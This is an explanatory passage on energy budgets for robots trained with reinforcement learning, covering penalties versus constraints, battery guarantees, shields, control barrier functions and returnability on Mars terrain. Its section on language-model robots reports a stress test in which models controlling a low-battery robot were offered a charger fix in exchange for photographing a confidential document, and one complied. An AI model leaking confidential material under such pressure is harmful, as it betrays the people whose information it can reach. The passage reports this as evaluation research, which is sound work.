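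Another result suggests that an adjustable multiplier isn't essential. The team tested the P3O algorithm, which multiplies any average energy use above the budget by a fixed weight and subtracts the result. With a weight of 1, P3O met the 60-joule budget and used a similar amount of energy, though it took longer to train. A barrier penalty, which gets steeper near the limit, was harder to set. At a strength of 1, the robot exceeded the budget, and at 10, it stayed upright for less time.

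So the humanoid results are stronger evidence for giving the learner a budget in joules than for any one way of enforcing it. They also don't explain why all nine ordinary penalties failed. One possible reason is that the multiplier started at zero, so the robot could begin learning to walk before energy use was penalized much, while a fixed penalty applied in full from the first step. Tessler and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their simulations, where a large fixed penalty could lead a robot to satisfy the limit early and never learn the task properly. Huang's team didn't test a penalty that starts later in training, like DoubleBee's.

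### Saving energy without a budget

Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad, which removes the part of each energy-saving update that would affect the task. They used ten simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, a dog and a humanoid, and measured energy as the total torque applied by the motors. PEGrad used 64% less torque than training without an energy term and earned a similar task reward. The paper describes 64% as the average saving in its introduction but as the maximum in its conclusion.

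The team also trained policies with four fixed penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.5, using three random seeds. The best weight varied between tasks. When the simulated dog was learning to run, a weight of 0.01 worked well and 0.1 made it crawl, but 0.1 was fine when it was learning to walk. For a humanoid learning to sit, both weights worked. On four of the six dog and four-legged robot tasks, PEGrad achieved a better trade-off between reward and torque than any fixed weight. On the other two, it did no better than the best fixed weights.

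While standing, a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, drew about 6% less current with a tuned torque penalty than with PEGrad. While walking, it drew 20% less with PEGrad than with the penalty. With the penalty, it also drew 9% more current while walking than it did with the manufacturer's own controller. However, the team had chosen the penalty weight that gave the best task reward. A heavier weight might have saved more energy with slightly less reward, so this test doesn't show how much energy a penalty can save.

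PEGrad also produced some strange gaits when Peri's team trained policies without having them imitate natural movement. One policy raised the robot's body to reduce torque, which left its legs little room to move, so it took short, rapid steps. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two. For the physical robot, the team added a reward for moving like the manufacturer's controller. PEGrad removed the need to tune an energy weight, but the designers still had to specify what counted as acceptable walking.

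### Searching for several weights at once

A robot usually has other requirements besides saving energy, and each one written as a penalty needs its own weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this makes the search harder. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements:

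- look at a marker at least 90% of the time,
- stay out of lava at least 99% of the time, and
- avoid running out of energy at least 99% of the time.

The character could stop to recharge. At each step, it lost a fixed number of points for every requirement it was breaking. The team tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. They did a separate training run of 3 million steps for each combination, followed by 1,000 test episodes.

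| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The search with all three requirements took more than a billion steps of simulated experience and produced no usable policy. The character didn't meet the requirements when the penalty weights were low, and high weights interfered with reaching the goal.

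Roy's team then wrote the requirements as constraints, using the same percentages as limits and giving each its own multiplier. The team also added limits on speed and time off the ground, for a total of five. When the team imposed one limit at a time, the character met it and still reached the goal. With all five at once, the character met the limits but didn't learn to reach the goal.

This happened partly because the team had made the multipliers and the weight on the task reward add up to 1. They did this because one multiplier had grown until training collapsed in an earlier test with an impossible limit. With five limits to satisfy, the multipliers took up most of the total and left the task reward with very little influence.

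Adding a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, solved the problem. When the character fell short of that rate, the constraint's multiplier also raised the weight on the ordinary task reward. The character then learned to reach the goal and meet all five limits. The method also worked in a much larger game world, with four limits and a required success rate of 80%, although training took up to 50 million steps.

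The weight search and the constrained method were tested under unequal conditions. The constrained character trained for 10 million steps when it had several limits, compared with 3 million for each set of penalties. It also had the extra constraint on success, which had no equivalent for the penalised characters. The team never ran the constrained method with exactly the three requirements used in the search. The grid may also have missed good marker weights below 0.1, the lowest value tested, because one of the two successful pairs used that value.

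Penalties still become much harder to tune as requirements are added. Trying every combination of seven values per weight would take 16,807 runs for five requirements, while a constrained method adjusts all five multipliers in the same run. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a smarter search would reduce the work. If a robot's only limit is on energy, the same search takes seven runs, so the case for a constraint is much weaker.

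### Constraints on other behaviour

Some experiments that favour constraints provide little evidence about energy savings, because the constraints apply to something else. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for seven legged robots with 11 constraints, including limits on joint angles, foot slippage and gait, but kept energy in the reward as a penalty on squared torque.

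That penalty was the only reward weight the team had to change from robot to robot. It ranged from 0.001 for Atlas, a large humanoid, to 0.03 for the small four-legged Mini-cheetah, even after an automatic correction for the robot's mass. The constraints didn't noticeably reduce torque either. When the team matched the two methods on how accurately a robot called Raibo followed speed commands, the torque score was 29.5 with constraints and 30.8 with a conventional reward, and each score varied by much more than the difference between them.

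The constraints did make the designers' work easier. The team moved both designs from Raibo to Anymal C, a robot about twice as heavy, without retuning them by hand. The constrained controller still followed commands well, but the conventional one became much worse. In another example, the team needed nine rounds of adjustment with penalties and three with constraints to stop a robot from hitting the ground with its body, reduce foot slippage and produce a trotting gait. The penalty search began with a weight of 1 for body contact and ended at 10,000, so a better first guess would have shortened it.

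Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs and had to stand up from a random starting pose. The team wrote the whole task as constraints, such as ending with every joint close to its target position. The robot learned to stand this way, but did not learn with any of five hand-designed rewards. On the physical robot, the policy succeeded from all 19 starting poses tested.

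The task had no energy limit, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward would fail. Their constraints had a separate adjustable weight for each of 12 joint targets, whereas the rewards combined all the joints into one score. The training algorithm also mattered, since the same constraints failed with PPO-Lagrangian, the method used for the underwater vehicles and the humanoid. The team also warns that constraints alone may not suit a task with no fixed target, such as walking as fast as possible. Using as little energy as possible also has no fixed target.

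### Were the penalties tuned as hard as the budgets?

A comparison is only fair if the team puts as much effort into the older method as into its own. These experiments vary widely in how much tuning the penalties received:

| Experiment | Penalty settings tried | Limits tried | Same energy measure for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one fixed weight, value not given | not given | no |
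| Huang and colleagues | 9 weights | 5 budgets | yes |
| Peri and colleagues | 4 weights in simulation | none, as PEGrad has no budget | yes |
| Roy and colleagues | 7, 49 and 343 combinations | one set, chosen in advance | yes |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 reward terms tuned by hand | some adjusted for each robot | energy was a penalty in both |
| Ishihara and colleagues | 5 reward designs | one set | no energy term |

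Of the two direct tests of an energy budget, only the humanoid study gave the penalty at least as many tries as the budget. To test whether the constrained method also needed careful tuning, the study varied the multiplier's adjustment speed by a factor of 100. Energy use settled near 60 joules each time. This is good evidence that budgets are easier to use than penalty weights, at least for that robot.

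Testing a wide range of penalty weights can still overlook a good one. Achiam and colleagues compared their constrained method with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very large constraint costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned the task. This shows how sensitive results can be to the penalty weight, but the team didn't test any weights between 1 and 5, where a good one might lie.

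*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) sets a better standard for this comparison, although it studies simulated driving and has no energy limit. For each of two penalty methods, the researchers drew 50 random sets of weights and trained an agent with each set for the same number of steps. They plotted the average speed and number of violations for every set, so readers can see the range of trade-offs that penalties achieved.

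### An experiment that would separate the effects

The underwater study tested two of the four possible combinations of energy measure and design:

| | Applied to command size | Applied to watts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight in the reward | tested | not tested |
| Budget with an adjustable multiplier | not tested | tested |

Testing the missing two would show how much of the saving came from measuring power correctly. The hybrid vehicle is a good choice for this test because it had the largest savings. If a fixed penalty on watts drew about as little power as the budget at the same success rate, the original bonus's main fault would be what it measured. If the penalty still did much worse after careful tuning, the constraint would explain more of the saving.

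Two further tests could show why an adjustable multiplier helps. Researchers could take the multiplier's final value from a successful constrained run and use it as a fixed weight in a new run. They could also record the multiplier throughout the constrained run and apply the same sequence of weights to a new policy, regardless of how much energy that policy uses. If the fixed weight worked, the multiplier's main benefit would be finding the right weight. If only the recorded sequence worked, the timing of the penalty would matter. If both failed, the multiplier would probably have to respond to the policy being trained.

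Every design should get the same number of training runs for tuning, including any runs used to choose a budget. Ten settings for each of the four combinations, with five random seeds per setting, would take 200 runs per task. The researchers should then test the chosen policies in several hundred new episodes and compare energy use at equal success rates, because a vehicle could otherwise appear efficient only because it had stopped holding its position.

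## Does meeting an average budget keep the battery from running out?

No, a robot can meet an average energy budget and still run out of battery, because the average doesn't depend on when the robot uses the energy. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) makes the same point about constrained Markov decision processes, where a limit on expected total consumption doesn't stop a robot from running out between two recharges.

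Suppose the example rover has a battery with 900 watt-hours of usable charge. Its solar supply and its average budget are both 300 watt-hours a day. The best policy under that budget is still to make the long drive, which uses 600 watt-hours, on half of all days and rest on the others. The rover could choose by tossing a coin each morning or by alternating between driving and resting. Either way, it would earn 5 points a day on average.

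If the rover alternates, its charge moves between 900 and 600 watt-hours. If it tosses a coin instead, a full battery runs out after 12 days on average.

### Why the coin toss empties the battery

A full battery holds three units of charge, each 300 watt-hours. A long drive uses two units while the sun supplies one, so the battery loses one. A rest day adds one unit, but if the battery is already full, that unit is lost. The charge therefore goes up or down by one unit a day at random, which is called a random walk.

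Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the average number of days until the battery is empty, starting from one, two or three units. One day passes, and then the rover is equally likely to be in either of two situations:

D₃ = 1 + ½D₃ + ½D₂

D₂ = 1 + ½D₃ + ½D₁

D₁ = 1 + ½D₂

The third equation has only one D on the right because a long drive that starts with one unit of charge empties the battery. The first equation simplifies to D₃ = D₂ + 2. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives D₂ = 2.5 + ¾D₂, so D₂ is 10, D₃ is 12 and D₁ is 6.

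Many rovers would run out of charge sooner than the average. One in eight would make a long drive on each of the first three days and drain its battery by the third evening. Just over half would run out by the ninth day, and about 95% within 30 days.

The battery runs out even though the rover's average use equals its supply, because surplus energy is wasted when the rover rests with a full battery. Up to the day the battery runs out, the coin gives as many rest days as long drives on average, so without waste the average charge would stay the same. But the battery ends three units lower, so the rover must have wasted an average of three units (900 watt-hours). The budget limits how much energy the rover uses, but it doesn't account for energy that the battery had no room to store.

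A bigger battery only delays the failure. A battery that holds n units lasts n(n + 1) days on average, so doubling the capacity to 1,800 watt-hours gives 42 days. A safety margin delays it less. If the rover makes the long drive with probability 40% instead of 50%, its average use falls to 240 watt-hours a day, and the original battery lasts about 21 days. As long as the rover ignores its charge and has some fixed chance of a long drive each day, it will eventually make enough long drives close together to drain the battery.

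Alternating works only because the sun supplies exactly 300 watt-hours every day. If dust on the solar panels cuts the supply to 150, an alternating rover that starts with a full battery runs out during its third long drive, on day five. A rover that makes the long drive only when its battery is full doesn't run out at either supply level, because it makes that drive every second day in good light and every fourth day under the dust.

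To follow that rule, the policy has to observe the remaining charge, and the learning objective has to treat an empty battery as a failure. A charge sensor alone isn't enough, because the coin-tossing rover would still satisfy its average budget if it had one.

### From an average to a limit in every run

Designers can choose from several guarantees between "within budget on average" and "never over budget". In a three-day run, the coin-tossing rover starts with 900 watt-hours and gains up to 900 more. If it uses at most 1,500, it will have at least 300 left throughout. In the table, C is the energy used in the run, B is the limit and α is a small share of runs, such as 5%.

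| Guarantee | Formula | The coin-tossing rover over three days |
|---|---|---|
| expected cost | E[C] ≤ B | uses 900 Wh on average |
| probability of exceeding the limit | P[C > B] ≤ α | has a 12.5% chance of using more than 1,500 Wh |
| average of the worst cases | min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/α } ≤ B | uses 1,500 Wh on average in the worst quarter of runs |
| every run | P[C ≤ B] = 1 | can use 1,800 Wh |

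With a limit of 1,500 watt-hours, the rover easily meets the first guarantee but fails the last. It meets the second only if the designer accepts failure in one of every eight runs.

The second type, called a *chance constraint*, limits how often the robot exceeds its energy budget, but not by how much. The risk also adds up over repeated runs. If months are independent, a robot with a 5% chance of a flat battery each month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

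The third is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average energy use of the worst fraction α of runs. In the formula, ν is the threshold where those runs begin. For the worst quarter of the rover's runs, ν is 1,200 watt-hours. Half of those runs use 1,200 and half use 1,800, so the average is 1,500. CVaR accounts for how far the robot goes over the limit, but the average can still be within the limit when one of the runs drains the battery.

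Some papers use the same name for a weaker quantity. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, limits the average excess, E[max(0, C − B)], which counts every run within the limit as zero. For the coin-tossing rover, the average excess is only 37.5 watt-hours, even though one run in eight ends with an empty battery.

A robot that recharges needs a slightly different version of the fourth guarantee. Its total energy use over several years will be far more than its battery holds, so the designer has to limit the charge itself:

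P[ bₜ ≥ b_min for every t ] = 1

Here bₜ is the charge at step t and b_min is the lowest level allowed.

An average constraint can sometimes give one of the stronger guarantees if the designer changes what it averages. Wachi and colleagues describe a standard inequality in which the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If the rover's expected number of days with a flat battery is at most 0.01, its chance of ever having one is at most 1%. This bound greatly overstates the risk if a flat battery stays flat, because a run that fails with 100 days to go counts 100 times. If the run instead ends at the first failure, the expected number of flat-battery days equals the probability of failure. The learner still has to estimate that probability from experience, which is difficult because a failure with a 1% chance occurs only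 about once in a hundred runs.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Instead of adjusting a multiplier until the average comes out right, the designer can show the policy how much of the budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this in a way that works with almost any training program. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) They add one number, z, to what the policy observes. It starts at the full budget, and each step's cost reduces it:

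zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − eₜ

The experiments used this version, which has no discounting and suits a battery. The robot gets its usual reward while z is zero or more, but once z is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces that reward at every step.

In the ideal version, the penalty is infinite. The team proves that if some policy has a finite score in that version, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1 and earns the most reward of any policy that does. A computer can't train with an infinite penalty, so the practical version uses a finite one. They show that as this penalty grows, the best achievable score approaches that of the ideal version.

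In one test, a simulated robot had to balance a double pendulum, a task that was hard to do well without incurring the cost being limited. Policies trained with an average limit incurred a lot of this cost from some starting positions and very little from others. They met the limit on average, but some of their runs looked like those of a policy with no limit. Policies trained with Sauté had far more consistent costs and the best overall results.

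The team also removed z from the policy's input but kept the penalty. The robot became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and did its task worse, presumably because it couldn't detect when it had budget to spare. Removing z did little harm in a simpler pendulum task, because every run started from nearly the same position and so had about the same budget left at a given time.

One policy can also work with many budgets. The team trained policies with random budgets between 5 and 100, then set a budget at the start of each test run. An operator could therefore give a robot a smaller budget on a cold day without retraining it.

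However, the theorem applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. In a harder set of tasks, where the robot senses obstacles with a simulated laser scanner, a few runs still went over the limit. A larger penalty doesn't always help. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back, which the team blames on numerical problems. Sauté also doesn't prevent violations during training.

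A solar rover breaks one of the method's assumptions. Sauté requires costs that are never negative, so that a robot within its budget at the end of a run must have been within it all along. Charging acts as a negative cost. A simulated rover could drop below zero on Tuesday and be back above it by Friday, while a real one would have stopped on Tuesday. The designer would have to replace z with the actual charge,

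bₜ₊₁ = min(900, bₜ + 300 − eₜ),

and end the run the first time it reaches zero. The 900 in the formula matters as much as the rest, since it stops the rover from counting on energy that it couldn't have stored.

### Softer penalties and budgets without an end

Jiang and colleagues also add the cost so far to the state, but use a finite penalty. It applies only to runs that go over the limit, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian penalty also applies to runs that comply.

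A small example shows the difference between an ordinary penalty and one that applies only to the risky routes. A robot can take one of two risky routes, each with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, or a safe route with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, and the robot must give each route a probability of at least 10%. With the ordinary penalty, the robot prefers the safe route only when the penalty weight exceeds 2.5, because the penalty also makes the safe route less attractive. When only the risky routes incur the penalty, a weight just above 1 is enough.

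Both methods produce the same policy, which takes the safe route 80% of the time and earns 4 points on average. A strict limit in every run would permit only the safe route, which earns 3, and the paper describes this as too conservative. That criticism is fair if the limit is on money or wear, but a limit on battery charge should hold in every run, because a policy that exceeds it in one run out of five strands the robot that often.

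A longer version of the work, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, gives the example of an electric car that must not run out before it reaches a charger or its destination. No policy can be relied on to meet such a limit in the best way if it ignores how much energy the car has already used. The paper also calculates how large the penalty has to be to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below α:

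weight ≥ (best score with no limit − best score with a strict limit) / (α × limit)

Over three days, the rover's best score is 30 points with no limit and 24 with a strict limit of 1,500 watt-hours, which allows two long drives and a short one. To keep the risk at 1%, the weight must be at least 6/(0.01 × 1,500) = 0.4 points per watt-hour. A run of three long drives would then lose 720 points. A penalty of just over 6 points would deter this rover, so the formula is very cautious, but it gives the designer a weight that is certain to be enough.

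These methods all assume that a run ends. For a robot that works indefinitely, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, track total overspending since the start, which can rise and fall. Call it z, and let Φ(z) be a penalty that is zero while z is zero or less, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. The reward at each step becomes

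r + Φ(z before the step) − Φ(z after the step)

The Φ terms mostly cancel over time, as in potential-based shaping. But here the last one stays in the total as a penalty for any remaining overspending, so it affects which policy is best.

The method learns without resets, and its total overspending after T steps is provably, with high probability, at most proportional to √T, apart from slowly growing factors. The average overspend per step therefore shrinks towards zero. But the permitted total keeps growing, and is about ten times as large after 100 times as many steps, so it can eventually exceed a battery's fixed capacity.

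The method also lets the robot build up more energy credit than its battery can hold. If the rover rests for ten days, z falls to −3,000 watt-hours, and the rover can then make ten long drives without penalty, even though its 900 watt-hour battery would be empty after three. This is the same mistake that makes the coin-tossing rover fail, and it comes from the team's goal of meeting a long-run average.

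### Planning with chargers in the model

If the designer knows how much energy each action uses and where the robot can recharge, a program can calculate a safe policy directly. The usual model for this is the *consumption Markov decision process*, which Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, introduced. It has a battery capacity, a fixed energy use for each action in each state, and certain *reload states* where the battery fills up at once. If b is the charge and c is the energy that the next action uses, the new charge is

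- b − c in an ordinary state, and
- capacity − c in a reload state.

If the result would be negative, the robot has run out and the run has failed.

Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, use a small example to show why the policy has to depend on the battery's charge. A robot with a 20-unit battery is looking for a target. It can go to a charger, which uses 2 units, or explore, which uses 5. Exploring leads to the target half the time. Otherwise, the robot needs 3 more units to return to where it started.

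A robot that always explores can have 12 units left after one unlucky attempt and 4 after two, then run out during the third. A robot that always goes to the charger is safe but never finds the target. These are the only two policies in which the robot always does the same thing whatever its charge, and neither works. The solution is to explore when the robot has at least 10 units and recharge otherwise.

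The program calculates the 10 units by working backwards from the charger. The robot needs 2 units to reach the charger from its starting point, 3 to get back to that point after an unlucky attempt, and 5 for the attempt itself. In a larger model, the program repeats this calculation for every state until the numbers stop changing. If the robot can't safely get from one charger to the next even on a full battery, the program removes that charger from the plan and starts again.

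The resulting policy finds the target with probability 1 and never runs out of energy. It can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model, partly because every recharge in this model is instant and complete. A more flexible model lets the robot gain energy gradually, but researchers know of no algorithm for it that is guaranteed to be as fast. This limitation matters for solar-powered robots, which gain energy slowly and in many places.

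The guarantee can fail if an action uses more energy than the designer specified. If an action usually takes 5 units but occasionally takes 8, the designer has to enter 8 or include the 8-unit case as a separate outcome.

### Shields

A shield uses the same calculation to supervise a policy that was produced separately. Ajdarów's team defines it as a function that takes everything the robot has observed so far and returns a list of permitted actions. For each situation, the program calculates the lowest charge from which the robot can still reach its goal without running out. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome, however unlikely, leaves at least that much charge.

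Ajdarów and colleagues call a shield *exact* if it blocks every action that could lead to an empty battery or a dead end, and no others. The learner can then look for the best policy among the permitted actions, without draining the battery to find out which actions are unsafe.

The robots don't always know where they are, so the program keeps a list of every place the robot could be and requires enough charge for the worst of them. The drawback is the number of possible lists, which is about a million for a robot with 20 possible locations. The robot must be able to read its charge and recognise a charger when it reaches one, but the charge sensor needn't be perfect. If it can be wrong by up to 2%, the robot can subtract 2% from each reading.

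Suppose the rover's shield keeps at least 300 watt-hours in reserve. A long drive lowers the charge by 300 watt-hours, so the shield permits one only when the charge is at least 600 and otherwise makes the rover rest. Even the coin-tossing policy then never runs out of charge. But it makes a long drive on only 40% of days and earns 4 points a day instead of 5, because it still wastes sunlight by resting when the battery is full. The shield makes the policy safe, but training or planning is still needed to find a good one.

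The shield must also allow for the lowest possible energy supply. If a dusty day can supply as little as 100 watt-hours, a long drive can lower the charge by 500 watt-hours, so the shield should permit a long drive only when the charge is at least 800 watt-hours.

For a satellite, the main risk is usually the part of each orbit that it spends in the Earth's shadow. Suppose this lasts 35 minutes and the satellite needs 100 watts for its computer, radio and heaters, or about 58 watt-hours in total. If taking a picture uses another 10 watt-hours, a shield with a floor of 20 watt-hours should block the camera at the start of the shadow unless the battery holds at least 88. Because orbits are very predictable, a satellite is easier to shield than a robot driving through sand.

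### Control barrier functions

A consumption model moves in steps, while a real robot's motors need new commands many times a second. *Control barrier functions* extend the idea of a charge limit to continuous movement. The designer writes a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller then has to satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive number. Far from the edge, h can fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all.

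For example, imagine a robot that draws 50 watts, moves at up to 1 metre per second and has a charger behind it. Let h be the charge left over after setting aside a reserve and the energy for the trip home. If the robot drives away from the charger at full speed, h falls by 100 watt-hours per hour, half of it for the power used now and half for the longer trip back. With k = 10 per hour, the condition works like this:

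| Spare charge h | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| 10 Wh or more | drive away at full speed |
| 7.5 Wh | drive away at half speed |
| 5 Wh | stay at the same distance or come closer |
| 0 | drive home at full speed |

On the way home, the robot's charge and the energy it still needs for the trip fall at the same rate, so it arrives with its reserve intact.

Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, use this approach to let robots carry on with a task for much longer than one battery charge. They keep the battery's energy E between a minimum and a maximum with the function

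h = (E_max − E)(E − E_min)

At every moment, the controller takes the command that the task calls for and finds the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition. When the battery has plenty of charge, the robot does its task. As the charge gets close to the minimum, the controller steers the robot towards a charging station or a sunny spot to satisfy the condition.

On its own, the condition that protects the battery would let the robot leave the charger after gaining only a little charge. The team therefore added a second condition that keeps the robot charging until the battery is nearly full. The controller may relax the second condition if necessary, but not the first. The team tested the method in simulation and on small wheeled robots that explored and monitored an area.

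The proof assumes that the designer knows how the robot moves and how its battery charges and discharges. The team compared its battery model with 24 hours of data from a solar-powered robot. The model is deliberately pessimistic, with the battery always draining as fast as it would with the motors at full power. The controller needs data on the light level at each place and time. There must also always be a command that satisfies the condition, and there is none if the robot is too far from the light to reach it in time.

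*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies the idea to a robot with a path back to its charging station. As the battery runs down, a reference point moves along the path towards the station, and the robot follows it. The proof again requires a model of how the robot moves and uses power, and it accounts for the limit on how strongly the robot can act.

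Magnus Egerstedt has built a wider approach to robot design, called robot ecology, on these methods. *Robot ecology* (2018) starts from the way an animal's habitat shapes its behaviour, and treats staying alive as a set of constraints. Each constraint is a barrier function, and the designer combines them with logical operations such as "and" and "or". In a later book on the subject, Egerstedt contrasts this with the usual search for the best policy for a particular task. A robot that has to last for months must put survival first and do its task with whatever freedom remains.

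The best-known example is SlothBot. *Long-duration robot autonomy*, a Georgia Tech thesis, describes it as a slow, solar-powered robot that travels along wires. According to the World Economic Forum's *Meet the ‘Slothbot’, that's monitoring the environment very, very slowly* (2019), its designers expected it to spend most of its time hanging still under dense trees and to move into the sun occasionally to recharge. A slow robot that needs little energy gives its controller a large margin for error. SlothBot's survival therefore depends partly on its mechanical design and partly on the mathematics, and neither would keep it running if it went without sun for long enough.

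### Robots steered by language models

Some robots now use a large language model, a program trained on text, to make high-level decisions. The easiest way to give such a robot an energy limit is to write it in the model's instructions, such as "Return to the dock when the battery falls below 20%." This doesn't guarantee that the robot will return, because the instruction is only one of the inputs that influence the model's choice, and nothing stops the robot if the model chooses something else.

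In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a small wheeled robot in an office. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, asked the models to find a package of butter and deliver it. The models could check the battery, drive, take photos, send messages and dock with the charger. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people who operated the robot remotely. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

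During early development, the charging dock stopped working when the robot, controlled by Claude Sonnet 3.5, was low on battery. At first the model responded sensibly, reporting that docking had failed with the battery at 19% and recommending that a person check the dock. But the program around it kept repeating the instruction to redock. After more than twenty failed attempts, the model was writing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. The team couldn't reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

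The team then deliberately created similar conditions by letting the battery run low and making the model believe its charger was broken. It offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps without realising the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the screen but described exactly where the laptop was. The team doesn't report how the models answered the same requests with a full battery, so the low charge may have made no difference.

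None of this tests whether a model obeys a battery rule, because the robot's instructions didn't contain one. In a different incident, the robot drove down some stairs, so the team told the model that it was controlling a wheeled robot. The model then tried to avoid stairs, but it often failed to recognise them in its camera images. Once, it moved closer to take a picture so that it could warn the team, and drove over the edge. A model could break a battery rule in the same way, by misjudging how far it is from the dock or how long the trip will take.

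It is better to put the rule in a shield, a short program that would compare the charge with the energy needed to reach the dock and replace the model's command with "dock" when the margin gets too small. The shield would work regardless of the model's output.

A shield that sends a robot home depends on a working dock, so it wouldn't have saved the robot at Andon Labs. Once the dock had failed, only a person could recharge the robot. The designer would have to set the battery threshold high enough to cover the wait for help as well as the trip home, and have the robot stop and call someone after two or three failed attempts to dock.

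## What changes when the robot cannot be reset?

If a robot's battery runs flat where nobody can reach it, the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. It also can't learn from the mistake, because it never gets another attempt.

Frequent resets hide these losses in ordinary training. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of robot time. A simulated robot that drains its battery at step 400 of 1,000 loses 600 steps of reward, then starts again with a full battery and one more example of what to avoid. A Mars rover can provide only one such example because it cannot be reset.

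### How a reward puts a price on survival

Suppose the example rover earns 4 points a day from short drives and could do so forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, its future is worth

4 + 0.99 × 4 + 0.99² × 4 + … = 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400 points

One morning, the rover could instead make a long drive across a steep slope. This earns 10 points, 6 more than the short drive, but ends the mission with probability p. The risk lowers the rover's expected return by about 400p points, so a rover that maximises return will choose the long drive whenever p is below 6/400, or 1.5%.

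The rover is again working correctly. Its reward has no term for survival, so staying alive is worth only the points it would go on to earn. If it faces the same choice every morning, it will take the risk each time. With a daily risk of 1.5%, that policy is worth about 402 points, compared with 400 for never taking the risk, but it has a 78% chance of destroying the rover within 100 days.

The value of survival depends heavily on the discount factor, which designers often choose for other reasons, such as faster training. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the value of the rover's future from 40 points to 4,000 and lowers the highest acceptable risk from about 17% to 0.15%.

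A penalty for failure changes how much risk the rover will accept for a given reward. To make the rover refuse any risk above 0.1% for 6 extra points, the designer has to subtract about 5,600 points when it fails. With that penalty, the rover will still accept a 1% risk to reach a rock worth 60 extra points.

A constraint can cap the probability of failure at 0.1%, however valuable the rock is. The cap should cover the whole mission, because daily risks add up. A learner with a cap may use all of its allowed risk on small gains, so a designer might want to add a penalty as well.

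With either a reward penalty or a constraint, the robot has to estimate how risky its actions are without learning from failures. If it crosses 100 similar slopes safely, the risk per crossing could still be as high as 3%, since a robot facing that risk has about a 5% chance of 100 safe crossings in a row. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 safe crossings in a row.

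### Why the robot must be able to return

Most exploration methods assume that the environment is *ergodic*, so that no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replace this assumption with a requirement on the policy. They imagine recalling the robot to its starting point at a random time T, and require

P[ the robot gets home after a recall at time T ] ≥ δ

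The probability takes into account everything the robot doesn't yet know about its surroundings. A policy that meets the requirement is called *δ-safe*. The robot must keep a way home open, but it only has to go back if someone recalls it.

This requirement, often called *returnability*, is stronger than avoiding bad states. A crater floor may be flat and sunny, so it wouldn't be listed as a hazard. But if the rover can drive down the crater wall and can't climb back up, it will be stuck there for the rest of its mission.

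Forbidding individual states or actions isn't enough in general. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the same action in the same state belongs to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, because the danger depends on how often the robot takes it. The robot also has to know which way back to use. Suppose a rover is in a valley with two exits, one safe and one leading to a trap. If it can't tell them apart, it has only a 50% chance of choosing the safe one.

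Keeping the robot able to return is awkward to write as a reward. Skalse and Abate call this a *modal* task, because it concerns what the robot could do as well as what it does. They prove that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in every environment. The designer would have to list all the states from which the robot can return, which requires a map that an exploring rover doesn't have yet.

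### Exploring simulated Mars terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel tested their method on height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. It began with a rough map made from orbit and measured nearby heights more accurately as it drove. Its goal was to reduce the uncertainty in its map, measured as entropy. The table gives the results after 15,000 time steps.

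| Required chance of return | Reduction in map uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

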